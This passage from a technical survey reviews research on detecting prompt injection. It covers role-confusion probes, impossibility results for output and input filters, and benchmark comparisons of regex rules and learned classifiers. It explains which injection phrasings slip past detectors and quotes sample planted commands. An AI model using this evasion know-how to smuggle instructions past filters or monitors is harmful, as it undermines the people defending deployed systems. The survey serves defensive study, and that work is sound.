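Yu and colleagues wrote 1,440 prompts of this kind, varying the role and the format independently. They trained one classifier on surface features, such as length, position and punctuation, and another on the internal states of the model processing the prompt. They evaluated both by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen instruction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of data, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

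In the strictest test, which reversed the link between role and format after training, a classifier using surface features scored 0.508, while classifiers using internal states scored 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. This shows that these models represent the difference between instruction and data in a form that a simple classifier can read. The surface features did not include the words themselves, so the test does not show how well a keyword filter would do.

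### How role probes work

A role probe is an activation probe that estimates which role a model assigns to each token. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built theirs as follows:

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model.
2. They wrapped each passage in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning. This gave 1,250 texts.
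3. They ran the model on each text and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes for every token at every layer. They left out the tags' own tokens.
4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the role from a single hidden state.

Because the passage is the same under all five tags, the probe cannot use the wording and has to learn how the tags change the hidden states. For a token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe gives a probability for each role, and Ye and colleagues call P(user | hₜ) the token's "Userness". They accepted a probe only if it identified the roles both in new passages and in real conversations, which were not part of its training data.

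The first test of the probes used a conversation about growing tomatoes and the model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85 per cent probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent without any tags and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. With everything tagged as user text, the same passages had a Userness of only 2 per cent.

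They then took 200 real conversations and compared the users' messages in their correct tags with the same conversations in tool tags. If the tags determined the role, Userness should fall to nearly zero in the last column.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

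These models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds, but for the system role, position matters more. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start scored close to 100 per cent on the system probe, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored about 5 per cent.

Behavioural tests also show that a message's official role does not determine which instruction a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that in tool and file-writing tasks, all 14 of their open-weight models followed an opening policy less often when it was in the system or developer message than when it was in a labelled user message.

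The relative influence of style and markers varies between models, though. Edelman and colleagues asked models which role had sent a given piece of text. Imitation markers around neutral text fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content alone hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content raised its accuracy against a few kinds of imitation marker to only 36.2 per cent, and training it against imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content.

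### Role confusion and attack success

Ye and colleagues call it role confusion when a model represents text from one source as if it came from another. They tested whether the amount of confusion, measured before the model writes anything, predicts whether an attack will succeed.

The first experiment covered 626 jailbreak attempts, with test texts that made the same argument in two styles. On average, the probe assigned the wrong role a probability of 79 per cent in one style, where 61 per cent of attempts succeeded, and 29 per cent in the other, where 10 per cent did. When Ye and colleagues sorted all the attempts by measured confusion, 9 per cent succeeded in the group with the least confusion and 90 per cent in the group with the most.

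In the second experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a planted command. The command was the same in all 1,000 attempts, but the text around it varied. It succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the group with the highest. A pattern filter with this command on its list would have blocked all 1,000 attempts. If the command were reworded, the filter would need a new rule, whereas the probe does not look for particular wording.

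The prediction is strong, but both experiments used only gpt-oss-20b. It is also harder to show that the state a probe reads causes the attack to succeed. Yu and colleagues changed the part of the hidden state that encodes whether text is an instruction or data, then checked whether Qwen-2.5-7B chose a different tool. The change never altered the choice at layers 8 to 16, but altered 82 to 98 per cent of choices at layers 18 to 22. A probe could already read the role before the edits began to have a strong effect, so it can read a role at a layer where changing that role makes no difference.

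*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) independently tested the role probes by adapting them to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. The test scored how much injected text resembled system text and compared the scores with those of 1,000 benign inputs. For successful attacks, the AUROC was 0.822 on Qwen and 0.802 on Gemma. For failed attacks, it was 0.631 and 0.757. This supports the link between role confusion and attack success, but the adapted probe is a fairly weak detector of injections in general, with an overall AUROC of 0.707 on Qwen and 0.770 on Gemma.

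Edelman and colleagues had better results with probes they trained on whole conversations made of random tokens. The application has the true role of each message, so it can raise an alarm when the probe predicts a different one. This resembles a check for parser differentials, but it is statistical and covers only one property of the text. The probes almost perfectly separated clean conversations from those with successful role imitation, but they cannot detect an injection that does not imitate another role.

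### Syntactic and semantic censorship

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of rule that a filter might enforce. Syntactic censorship restricts the string itself, for example by forbidding a fixed list of words. Semantic censorship restricts the string's meaning, for example by forbidding instructions for illegal activities.

The kettle shop's ban on the string "red kettle" is syntactic, while a ban on asking for a red kettle in any words would be semantic. Pattern filters can enforce only syntactic rules, and they can't enforce all of those. For example, they can't check whether brackets are nested correctly.

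Glukhov and colleagues show that semantic rules can be impossible to enforce, starting with programs, whose meaning is exactly defined. Suppose a filter should block every program that would ever print "red kettle". For any program M, we can build a new program that runs M without printing anything, then prints "red kettle" if and only if M halts. A filter that was right about every program would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such filter exists.

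Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others do not. Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem to filters on a language model's inputs as well as its outputs. No filter can correctly judge every program in a prompt by what the program would do.

They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and text length, but they cite the long and unfinished effort to detect malware as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too. That is reasonable evidence about programs, but Rice's theorem does not cover a story about a sea captain, because the story is not a program.

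### Outputs in code

Glukhov and colleagues prove a second theorem that does hold for texts of limited length. It makes two assumptions:

- If a string is forbidden, any reversible encoding of it is also forbidden when the reader knows how to decode it.
- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes to its output.

Under these assumptions, a filter that checks only the output, and has no information about what the reader can decode, must permit either every string or none.

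Suppose that "red kettle" is forbidden and "ring the bell" is permitted, and let a transformation swap these two strings and leave all others unchanged. By the second assumption, the model can compose the answer "red kettle", apply the swap, and output "ring the bell". A reader who knows the swap recovers "red kettle", so by the first assumption "ring the bell" is forbidden too, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any other pair, so forbidden and permitted strings cannot both exist.

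The second assumption is very strong. Glukhov and colleagues note that models make mistakes when they transform text, although a model that can run code makes fewer. The swap also gives an attacker little, because anyone who can name the forbidden answer in advance already has it. In practice, an attacker would need a transformation that works on text they have not yet seen.

The filter also has no access to the transformation. If it did, and a finite transducer could do the decoding, a single automaton could decode the output and search it for banned phrases. A filter that also reads the prompt may find the transformation described there. Glukhov and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply to filters that use both input and output, and that it does not show that filtering inputs is impossible.

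The published version of the paper, *Position* (Glukhov et al., 2024), proposes syntactic censorship as a way to get guarantees. These guarantees cover a text's form, but text in a permitted form can still carry a forbidden meaning.

### When an exact guard exists

Amer and colleagues study when a filter on a model's outputs, which they call a guard, can be exact. A guard can be any algorithm that reads a prompt and an output and then blocks or passes the output. Their Theorem 1 assumes that for every string, some prompt and some sequence of random choices lead the model to produce it. Under this assumption, an exact guard for a set B of forbidden outputs exists if and only if B is decidable.

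If B is decidable, the guard can run the algorithm that decides it. For the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists. The following procedure decides whether any string w belongs to B:

1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until it outputs w. This search always ends, because every string is a possible output.
2. Give w to the guard, together with the prompt that produced it.
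3. If the guard blocks w, then w is in B. If the guard passes w, it is not.

The procedure would be too slow to be practical, but decidability does not depend on speed. The search is necessary because an exact guard only has to be right about outputs that the model can produce from the given prompt.

If B is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs, because a table of corrections could turn a guard with only finitely many errors into an exact one. A sound guard must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs. Using another language model as the guard does not help, because that model is also an algorithm. Amer and colleagues prove that any guard that makes random choices and always gives an answer still gets some output wrong with a probability of at least one half.

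It can also be impossible to check whether a guard is sound. For any program M, one can build a guard that blocks a string of length n unless M halts within n steps. If M never halts, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If M does halt, the guard passes all sufficiently long strings, some of which are forbidden when B is infinite. An algorithm that could tell from a guard's code whether it was sound would therefore solve the halting problem. By contrast, when B is regular, an algorithm can check whether a classical pattern filter blocks all of it.

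These results count errors but don't measure how often they occur. As explained earlier, a sound guard can have a low average error even when the policy is undecidable.

Theorem 1 also does not apply to a model with a length limit, for which an exact guard always exists, if only as a look-up table. But when B is undecidable, no algorithm can build the right guard for every limit, because we could then decide whether any string is in B by building the guard for that string's length and running it. Someone may still find an exact guard for a particular system with a particular limit.

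### Form, truth, behaviour and effect

Amer and colleagues apply the theorem to four kinds of policy, each of which looks further beyond the text itself.

| What the policy judges | Forbidden outputs | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Texts that contain a banned phrase | Yes | A finite automaton recognises them |
| Truth | False statements of arithmetic | No | Gödel's first incompleteness theorem |
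| Behaviour | Programs that perform a harmful action | No | The halting problem |
| Effect on a recipient | Messages that lead an idealised recipient to a harmful action | No | The recipient can carry out any program |

The policy on truth forbids every false statement about whole numbers that uses addition and multiplication, and permits every true one. Gödel's theorem implies that no algorithm can even list all the true statements without including false ones. But if the statements use addition and not multiplication, an algorithm can decide which are true.

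Amer and colleagues adapt Rice's theorem to the actions a program takes while it runs, because a program can do harm without ever finishing. An algorithm can confirm that a program is harmful by running it until the harm occurs. It cannot confirm that a program is safe this way, because the harmful action might still come later. The problem is decidable if the length of every program's run is known in advance.

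For the last row, a recipient is anything that responds to a message with a sequence of actions. A recipient is "instructable" if an algorithm can turn any program into a message that makes the recipient carry out the program exactly. Judging messages to such a recipient is therefore at least as hard as judging programs.

A role-play attack belongs in this row because the harm lies in what the text leads its reader to do. But the theorem does not prove that role-play attacks are undecidable, since it assumes an instructable recipient, which never makes a mistake and has unlimited time and memory. No person is like this, and neither is a language model with a limited context. Amer and colleagues write that their result "is not a theorem about persuasion", and that an agent does not become an instructable recipient just by reading documents.

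### From outputs to prompts

Theorem 1 is about outputs, but its condition also applies to a fixed set B of forbidden prompts. This case needs no assumption about what the model can produce, because a user can type any string if there is no length limit. The same limits therefore apply to policies on form, truth and behaviour when they cover the contents of a prompt. For instance, no algorithm can exactly enforce a ban on prompts that contain a harmful program.

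For jailbreaks, B would be the set of prompts that get a forbidden answer from a particular model. Although this set is defined by the model's behaviour, it is decidable if the model always stops, its random choices are fixed in advance, and an algorithm can recognise forbidden answers. A filter can then run the model on each prompt and check the answer before anyone sees it. This filter is exact, but it needs as much computation as the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that some models have adversarial prompts that filters much faster than the model cannot reliably detect.

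Prompt injection is harder to define as a set of strings because it depends on what the system's owner and user intended. An email containing "Reply as a sea captain" is harmless if the user asked the model to follow the email's instructions, but an injection if the user asked only for a summary. To tell these cases apart, a filter needs the user's request as input, as DataFilter does, and it still has to infer what the user meant.

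## Learned classifiers measured against pattern filters

A learned classifier doesn't need a list of forbidden phrasings. Developers collect texts, label each one malicious or benign, and train the classifier until its answers mostly match the labels. They hope it will catch phrasings that nobody listed, such as "a kettle the colour of a tomato". Published tests show that it often does, but the results depend heavily on which texts the testers choose.

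### From a text to a verdict

A classifier computes a score for the text and compares it with a threshold. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) uses one of the simplest kinds, a linear support vector machine (SVM). The SVM checks the text for up to 15,000 fragments of three to five characters. Training gives each fragment a weight, which is positive if it is more typical of attacks and negative if it is more typical of benign text. The score is a constant plus the weights of all the fragments present, and the classifier flags the text if the score is above 0.

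Suppose the kettle shop trains such a classifier to block requests for red kettles, and the classifier learns a weight of +1.0 for "kett", a weight of +0.8 for "red" at the start of a word, and a constant of −1.5.

- "I want a red kettle" scores 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, so the shop blocks it.
- "I want a kettle in red" also scores 0.3, although the rule `(red|blue) kettle` missed it.
- "Do you sell infrared kettles?" scores 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and passes, as it should.
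- "I want a kettle the colour of a tomato" also scores −0.5 and passes, which is a mistake.

The best version of Corll's SVM records only whether a fragment is present, not how often. A finite automaton could do the same by storing in its state which fragments it has seen, so the strings that the SVM flags form a regular language, even if the automaton would be far too large to build. If the SVM outperforms a set of regular expressions, it does so because training found a better regular language than the people who wrote the rules did, not because it recognises a higher class of language.

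Most other classifiers in these studies are transformers. They split the text into tokens, represent each token as a list of numbers, and pass the lists through a fixed number of layers that combine information from different tokens. The last step produces a score between 0 and 1, and the usual threshold is 0.5. A tester can also use a general language model as a classifier by asking it whether a text contains an injection and taking the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score.

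Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign texts, so a recall figure means little without a false-positive rate. Many testers set the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and report the recall at that setting.

### Two direct comparisons

Corll tested the SVM on 248 attacks and 276 benign texts in four languages. It caught 96.0 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 11.2 per cent of the benign texts. The 22-million-parameter version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifier caught 44.4 per cent and wrongly flagged 5.1 per cent. A set of 75 handwritten regular expressions had a recall of only 14.1 per cent but a precision of 99.2 per cent.

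The recall and precision listed for the regular expressions can't both come from these 524 texts, although Corll's table lists them there. A recall of 14.1 per cent would mean that they caught 35 of the 248 attacks. With 35 correct alarms, precision would be 100 per cent with no false alarms and 97.2 per cent with one, and neither matches the table. The regular expressions probably ran on a larger set of texts. This makes the comparison less exact, but the gap in recall is so wide that it is unlikely to change which method caught more.

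The test also favours the SVM over Prompt Guard 2, because the SVM's training texts covered the same languages and attack types as the test. Corll paired malicious and benign examples within each combination of language and attack type, so that the classifier could not rely on language or format as a shortcut. Checking for duplicates also mattered, because nearly a fifth of the test texts had leaked into the training data of one early comparison model.

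In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) studied applications that search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt. A large language model wrote 5,233 pairs of a user request and a retrieved document, and a second model checked the labels. Rai then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on part of this data and tested six detectors on 659 other pairs.

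The last column of the table comes from a separate test of 120 matched pairs of documents. Both documents in each pair contain the same sentence, which is a legitimate part of one and an injection in the other. For example, "Delete all previous output" is normal in a software manual but suspicious in a news story. A detector succeeds on a pair only if it labels both documents correctly.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Both documents correct |
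|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained for the task | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained for the task | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |

Here the regular expressions had higher recall and fewer false positives than Llama Guard, which was trained for general safety rather than prompt injection. They also caught far more attacks than the untrained Qwen model, but flagged more than twice as many benign documents. Prompt-Guard-86M, the predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, caught most attacks but also flagged most of the benign documents.

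The trained model receives the user's request as well as the document, while the regular expressions and the three public classifiers receive only the document. This explains little of its lead in the main test, since when Rai withheld the request, recall fell only to 98.7 per cent and false positives rose to 3.8 per cent. A bigger advantage is probably that the same language model generated the training and test data, which share attack templates. On 300 passages from another source, which contained invented facts but no instructions, the trained model caught 0.7 per cent, the untrained one 14.3 per cent and the regular expressions none. Such passages are misinformation rather than prompt injection in the usual sense, but the drop suggests that training narrowed what the model flags.

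About half the texts in each test are attacks, so precision is much higher than it would be on ordinary traffic. If one message in a thousand were an attack and the rates above held, under 1 per cent of the messages flagged by Corll's SVM would be attacks, and under 4 per cent of those flagged by Rai's trained model.

### Why regex recall varies so much

The recalls of 14.1 and 68.8 per cent come from testing different rules on different attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the same set of regular expressions on several public collections, so the differences in the next table are due only to the attacks.

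| Collection | Attacks caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 1.7% |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 48.6% |
| Garak | 3,294 of 5,968 | 55.2% |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 128 of 200 | 64.0% |
| InjecAgent | 1,796 of 2,108 | 85.2% |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 | 97.8% |

Much of the spread comes from how the attacks are worded. Across Garak, Open-Prompt-Injection and InjecAgent, the rules caught about 92 per cent of attacks that openly tell the model to discard its earlier instructions, and about 99 per cent of attempts to extract private data, which often contain distinctive strings such as web addresses. They caught only about 37 per cent of injections that look like ordinary requests. LLMail-Inject consists mostly of open overrides, while the deepset attacks are mostly paraphrases.

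Munirathinam concludes that pattern matching has a structural ceiling of 35 to 45 per cent on the injections that look like ordinary requests. The evidence doesn't support a ceiling that precise, because recall on these injections ranged from 11.7 to 75.4 per cent and every result comes from one set of rules. Someone could always add rules for the missed attacks, but their usefulness would depend on how many benign requests they also blocked.

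Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, show how much a test collection can inflate a filter's measured performance. They audited their own system, which screens text passing between language models and external tools. Its rule engine has 93 regular expressions and decodes seven kinds of encoding before matching. On 5,000 texts, it had a recall of 61.1 per cent and a false-positive rate of 6.0 per cent.

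About two thirds of those texts consist of another text inside one of five fixed frames, which imitate a tool call. Four of the frames appear only around attacks, and the fifth appears only around benign texts. Each of the four malicious frames contains its own suspicious phrase. A rule that checks only for these four frames, ignoring the text inside them, catches 72.8 per cent of the attacks with no false positives, which beats the 93 regular expressions on both recall and false-positive rate. On texts without frames or duplicates, the rule engine's recall falls to 43.5 per cent, while its false-positive rate remains 6.0 per cent.

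The audit also found that, instead of this rule engine, the full system used another rule module, which caught 83.5 per cent of the attacks but flagged 52.7 per cent of the benign texts. Adding a stage that compares each text with labelled examples, using a learned measure of similarity, raised recall to 94.8 per cent, but its larger effect was to cut false positives to 11.7 per cent. These figures count a referral to a human reviewer as a detection, and the system referred 68.5 per cent of all texts.

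Adding keyword features can also make a learned classifier worse. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in a prompt, then added yes-or-no features for typical attack phrases. They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each class and averages the two scores. A perfect score is 1.

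| Test | Words only | Words and attack phrases | DeBERTa, a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Injections and benign prompts with attack-like words | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Standard injection benchmark | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

In the second test, adding the phrase features reduced recall from 23.2 to 1.1 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The classifier had learned to associate these phrases with attacks, but many benign prompts in the test also contained them. Akinrele and Gowda did not test a filter made only of rules, so the table doesn't show how regular expressions compare with the learned models. A simple word-based classifier did beat a transformer on two of the three tests.

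### Pattern matches on real web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applied phrase rules outside test collections, searching 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. The search used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which builds one automaton for a whole list of phrases, much like the five-state automaton for abac. Its running time is proportional to the length of the text. Learned detectors would have required too much computation at this scale.

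The phrases matched 31,206 times, including some results from two search engines for internet servers. The team confirmed 15,387 of these matches (49.3 per cent) as real injections. Many of the rest were tutorials, news articles and code examples that discuss prompt injection. In the general web crawl alone, the team confirmed 12,075 of 27,860 matches (43.3 per cent).

Even that may be too high, because the team counted every match in the HTTP headers, the technical fields that a server sends with a page, as real without inspecting it. At least 5,408 of the confirmed matches in the crawl were in headers. Without them, the team confirmed at most 30 per cent.

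In the crawl, about nine pages per million contained matches but no confirmed injection. This false-positive rate is extremely low, so a filter like this might annoy very few users. Yet more than half the matches were false, because real injections are also extremely rare.

The study's recall is unknown, since nobody checked the pages without a match. The search could only find phrasings similar to those on its list, so it would have missed injections in ordinary language. Among the confirmed injections, 54 templates account for 95 per cent. This could be because people who plant injections mostly copy each other, which would help pattern filters, or because the search missed more varied phrasings.

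### Classifiers outside their training data

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen public detectors on the kind of text that an agent's tools return. For benign examples, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench in environments without attacks. Liu then planted published attacks, repeated the calls and labelled every changed output as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

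The next table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent for five of the detectors. The last column shows the share of benign AgentDojo outputs that each detector flagged at its normal threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Benign outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
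| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

ProtectAI v2 caught 88.8 per cent of the attacks in Rai's test, but here it catches almost nothing at a strict threshold. PIGuard is the best of the fifteen on BIPIA but one of the worst on AgentDojo. PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated." the highest possible score. A single false alarm can stop a task, so at its normal threshold PIGuard would have interrupted 59.8 per cent of AgentDojo tasks.

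PIGuard's training data explain its results fairly well. They include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but none containing the attacks Liu used for testing. They also include 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8 per cent of those containing a new one, so training on the wording did not help. Horizon-Labs's training data included none of the attacks, but did include documents and tool results with planted instructions. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than the attack strings in them.

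By contrast, a pattern filter with the right rule would find a listed instruction equally well in a short prompt and in a tool result, and earlier exposure to similar documents would not improve its detection.

Formatting also affects the classifiers. AgentDojo writes its tool results in YAML, which labels each value with a key. When Liu removed the keys, PIGuard flagged 6.7 per cent of the benign outputs instead of 20.0, and it caught about the same share of attacks. Removing HTML tags and other markup from software documentation reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 24.6 to 5.6 per cent and ProtectAI v2's from 9.8 to 4.2 per cent. Another detector, Sheltron, takes a label for the source of the text. Changing that label from "other" to "tool result" reduced its false positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent.

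These changes are easy to make and worthwhile, but they do not fix a detector's failures on inputs outside its training data. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, PIGuard still caught only 3.0 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks without the keys.

Rules can be just as sensitive to format as learned classifiers. The rule module in Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's system flagged 6.0 per cent of a set of benign texts when they appeared alone, and 100 per cent of the same texts when they appeared inside the benign frame. Unlike with a classifier, a developer can trace such a mistake to particular rules.

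### Benign wording and quoted attacks

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured how three classifiers score planted instructions that are harmless in themselves, such as a request to translate the answer into another language. Each classifier scored the instructions first alone and then inside a document.

| Detector | Average score alone | Average score in a document |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 |
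| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 |

ProtectAI v2 gives an instruction a much lower score when it is placed in a document, even though that placement is what makes it an indirect injection. The Prompt Guard models give low scores whether the instruction is inside or outside a document. Biswas argues that the detectors respond more to harmful content than to the presence of a planted instruction.

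Scores this low would generally pass at a threshold of 0.5. In the main experiment, Biswas set much lower thresholds, between 0.004 and 0.028, so that each detector flagged 1 per cent of a set of benign prompts. The detectors still missed between 69 and 97 per cent of the planted instructions that changed the form or language of the answer. The 1 per cent false-positive rate also did not hold on benign emails and tables, of which ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7 per cent.

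Biswas mainly claims that the detectors are almost certain whenever they miss an attack, with an average score on the missed attacks of at most 0.01. For these three detectors, the thresholds nearly guarantee this result, because an attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, so the average cannot exceed 0.028. The high miss rates are better evidence of a problem.

Biswas ran the injections on Qwen2.5-7B with no other defence, and 41 per cent succeeded, including some that the detectors had missed. The two larger detectors did not selectively stop the attacks that worked. For one, 38 per cent of the attacks it missed and 46 per cent of those it caught succeeded in this test. For the other, the figures were 44 and 37 per cent.

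A filter can also wrongly flag a text that only discusses an attack. Corll collected 2,386 benign documents about security, many of which quote attacks. The SVM flagged 51.9 per cent of them, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3 per cent. Raising the SVM's threshold from 0 to 2 cut the share it flagged to 12.3 per cent, but a higher threshold can also let more attacks through. A phrase rule can distinguish discussing an attack from attempting one only by listing exceptions, and the classifiers here do not distinguish them reliably either.

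### What a transformer can recognise

These failures come mostly from training, but transformers also have formal limits. The theorems behind these limits apply to networks with a fixed number of layers and inputs of any length. Real classifiers often truncate their input to 512 tokens. That leaves finitely many possible inputs, so a finite automaton could in principle reproduce all of a classifier's outputs, though it would again need an enormous number of states.

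Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied whether transformers can determine if a text contains an even number of a's. An automaton needs two states for this. Each transformer layer combines tokens by weighted averages. Hahn proved that, under mild conditions, changing one token in a text of n tokens changes the final score by at most a constant divided by n. But changing a single a to a b always reverses the correct answer, so two long texts that differ only in that letter get almost the same score even though they need opposite answers.

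The task is still possible, because the scores could fall on opposite sides of the threshold by a tiny margin. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that gives the right answer at every input length. They also showed that layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers between layers, can keep the margin from shrinking. Networks still have difficulty learning such a solution from examples.

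Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a more general limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. If a transformer's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input's length, a circuit of fixed depth can simulate it. Each gate in the circuit checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on, and the number of gates grows polynomially with the input's length. The problems that such circuits can solve make up the class TC⁰.

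TC⁰ includes some languages that no finite automaton recognises, such as aⁿbⁿ and correctly nested brackets, but it probably excludes some regular languages. For example, suppose five different kettles stand on a shelf and a text lists swaps, such as "swap the first and the third". The lists that return every kettle to its starting place form a regular language, because an automaton can recognise them with 120 states, one for each order of the kettles. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that contains it. If so, no transformer of fixed depth and this precision recognises the kettle language at every length.

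Neither an automaton nor a transformer is stronger in every respect. An automaton can follow a long chain of changes one step at a time, but its memory is fixed. A transformer's memory grows with the length of the text, because it keeps numbers for every token, but it has a fixed number of layers in which to combine them.

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao et al., 2021) describes a transformer that checks brackets nested up to depth D with D + 1 layers. The memory it needs for each token grows only with the logarithm of the number of bracket types. For ten types and a depth of 10, it needs 11 layers, while a finite automaton needs over 11 billion states. The network is a theoretical construction in which each attention step selects a single position. It shows that suitable weights exist, but doesn't show that training on examples of prompt injection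 would find them.

Writing out intermediate steps removes some of the limits. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a transformer can recognise every regular language if it is allowed to write a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the length of the input. Most classifiers produce a verdict without writing any intermediate steps. Rai's trained model writes only about 36 words of reasoning first, and even that raises the time for a single request to roughly 300 to 400 milliseconds, compared with less than one millisecond for Rai's regular expressions.

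These theorems do not explain the misses in the tests above, because detecting a translation request in an email does not require counting a's or tracking five kettles. The theorems matter more if a developer wants a classifier to enforce an exact rule about structure, but an ordinary parser is simpler and more reliable for that.

### Proofs and test results

A developer can prove how a pattern filter built from classical regular expressions will behave on every possible input. For example, the five-state automaton provably blocks every text that contains abac. When the rules change, an algorithm can check whether the new version still blocks everything the old one did.

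The developer of a learned classifier can usually judge it only by test results. Retraining can change the verdict on any text, and there are too many texts to compare the old and new versions on all of them. A perfect result on a sample does not rule out errors, because a classifier that misses 1 per cent of attacks still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all of 300 randomly chosen ones.

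Confidence intervals account only for sampling error. Corll gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 93.4 to 98.3 per cent for the SVM's recall, which applies to attacks drawn from the same source as the test set. An interval calculated from PIGuard's results on BIPIA could not have predicted its 2.1 per cent result on AgentDojo. Attackers also don't choose attacks at random, so Liu describes the measured detection rates as upper bounds.

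Systems that combine several components can give different answers to the same text. In the audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, a component that adjusted the thresholds behaved differently at the start of a run, so the system denied twelve malicious texts early on but only referred identical copies to a human later. The rule engine always gave identical texts the same verdict, but a language model that reviewed uncertain cases gave different verdicts in 23 of 360 groups of identical texts, although its developers had turned off random sampling.

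However, proofs about a pattern filter concern strings, while the developer usually wants to stop attacks. To find out how many attacks the filter stops, the developer has to measure its recall on real attacks, which raises the same problems of sampling and choice of test set. Measured recall for Munirathinam's rules ranged from 1.7 to 97.8 per cent.

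## Filters weaker than the model, and defences inside it

A separate prompt filter usually takes much less compute to run than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some models, this difference alone prevents any fast filter from telling harmful prompts from innocent ones. They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. Several AI companies already use defences inside the model, but the theorem does not show that these work.

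### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set number of computing steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do not open it any sooner. The sender can lock the message quickly.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner's 1996 design uses repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two secret primes to get a number n, then publishes n, a starting number and the number of steps, t. To open the puzzle, you square the starting number, keep the remainder after dividing by n, and repeat this with each new remainder until you have done t steps. The last remainder is the key to the message.

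The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so n is 33, and let the starting number be 2 and t be 10. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. The sender instead divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are large, there is no known comparable shortcut for anyone who doesn't know them. Nobody has proved that none exists, but decades of cryptographic practice support the assumption that none does.

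### The theorem and its assumptions

Ball and colleagues assume the following:

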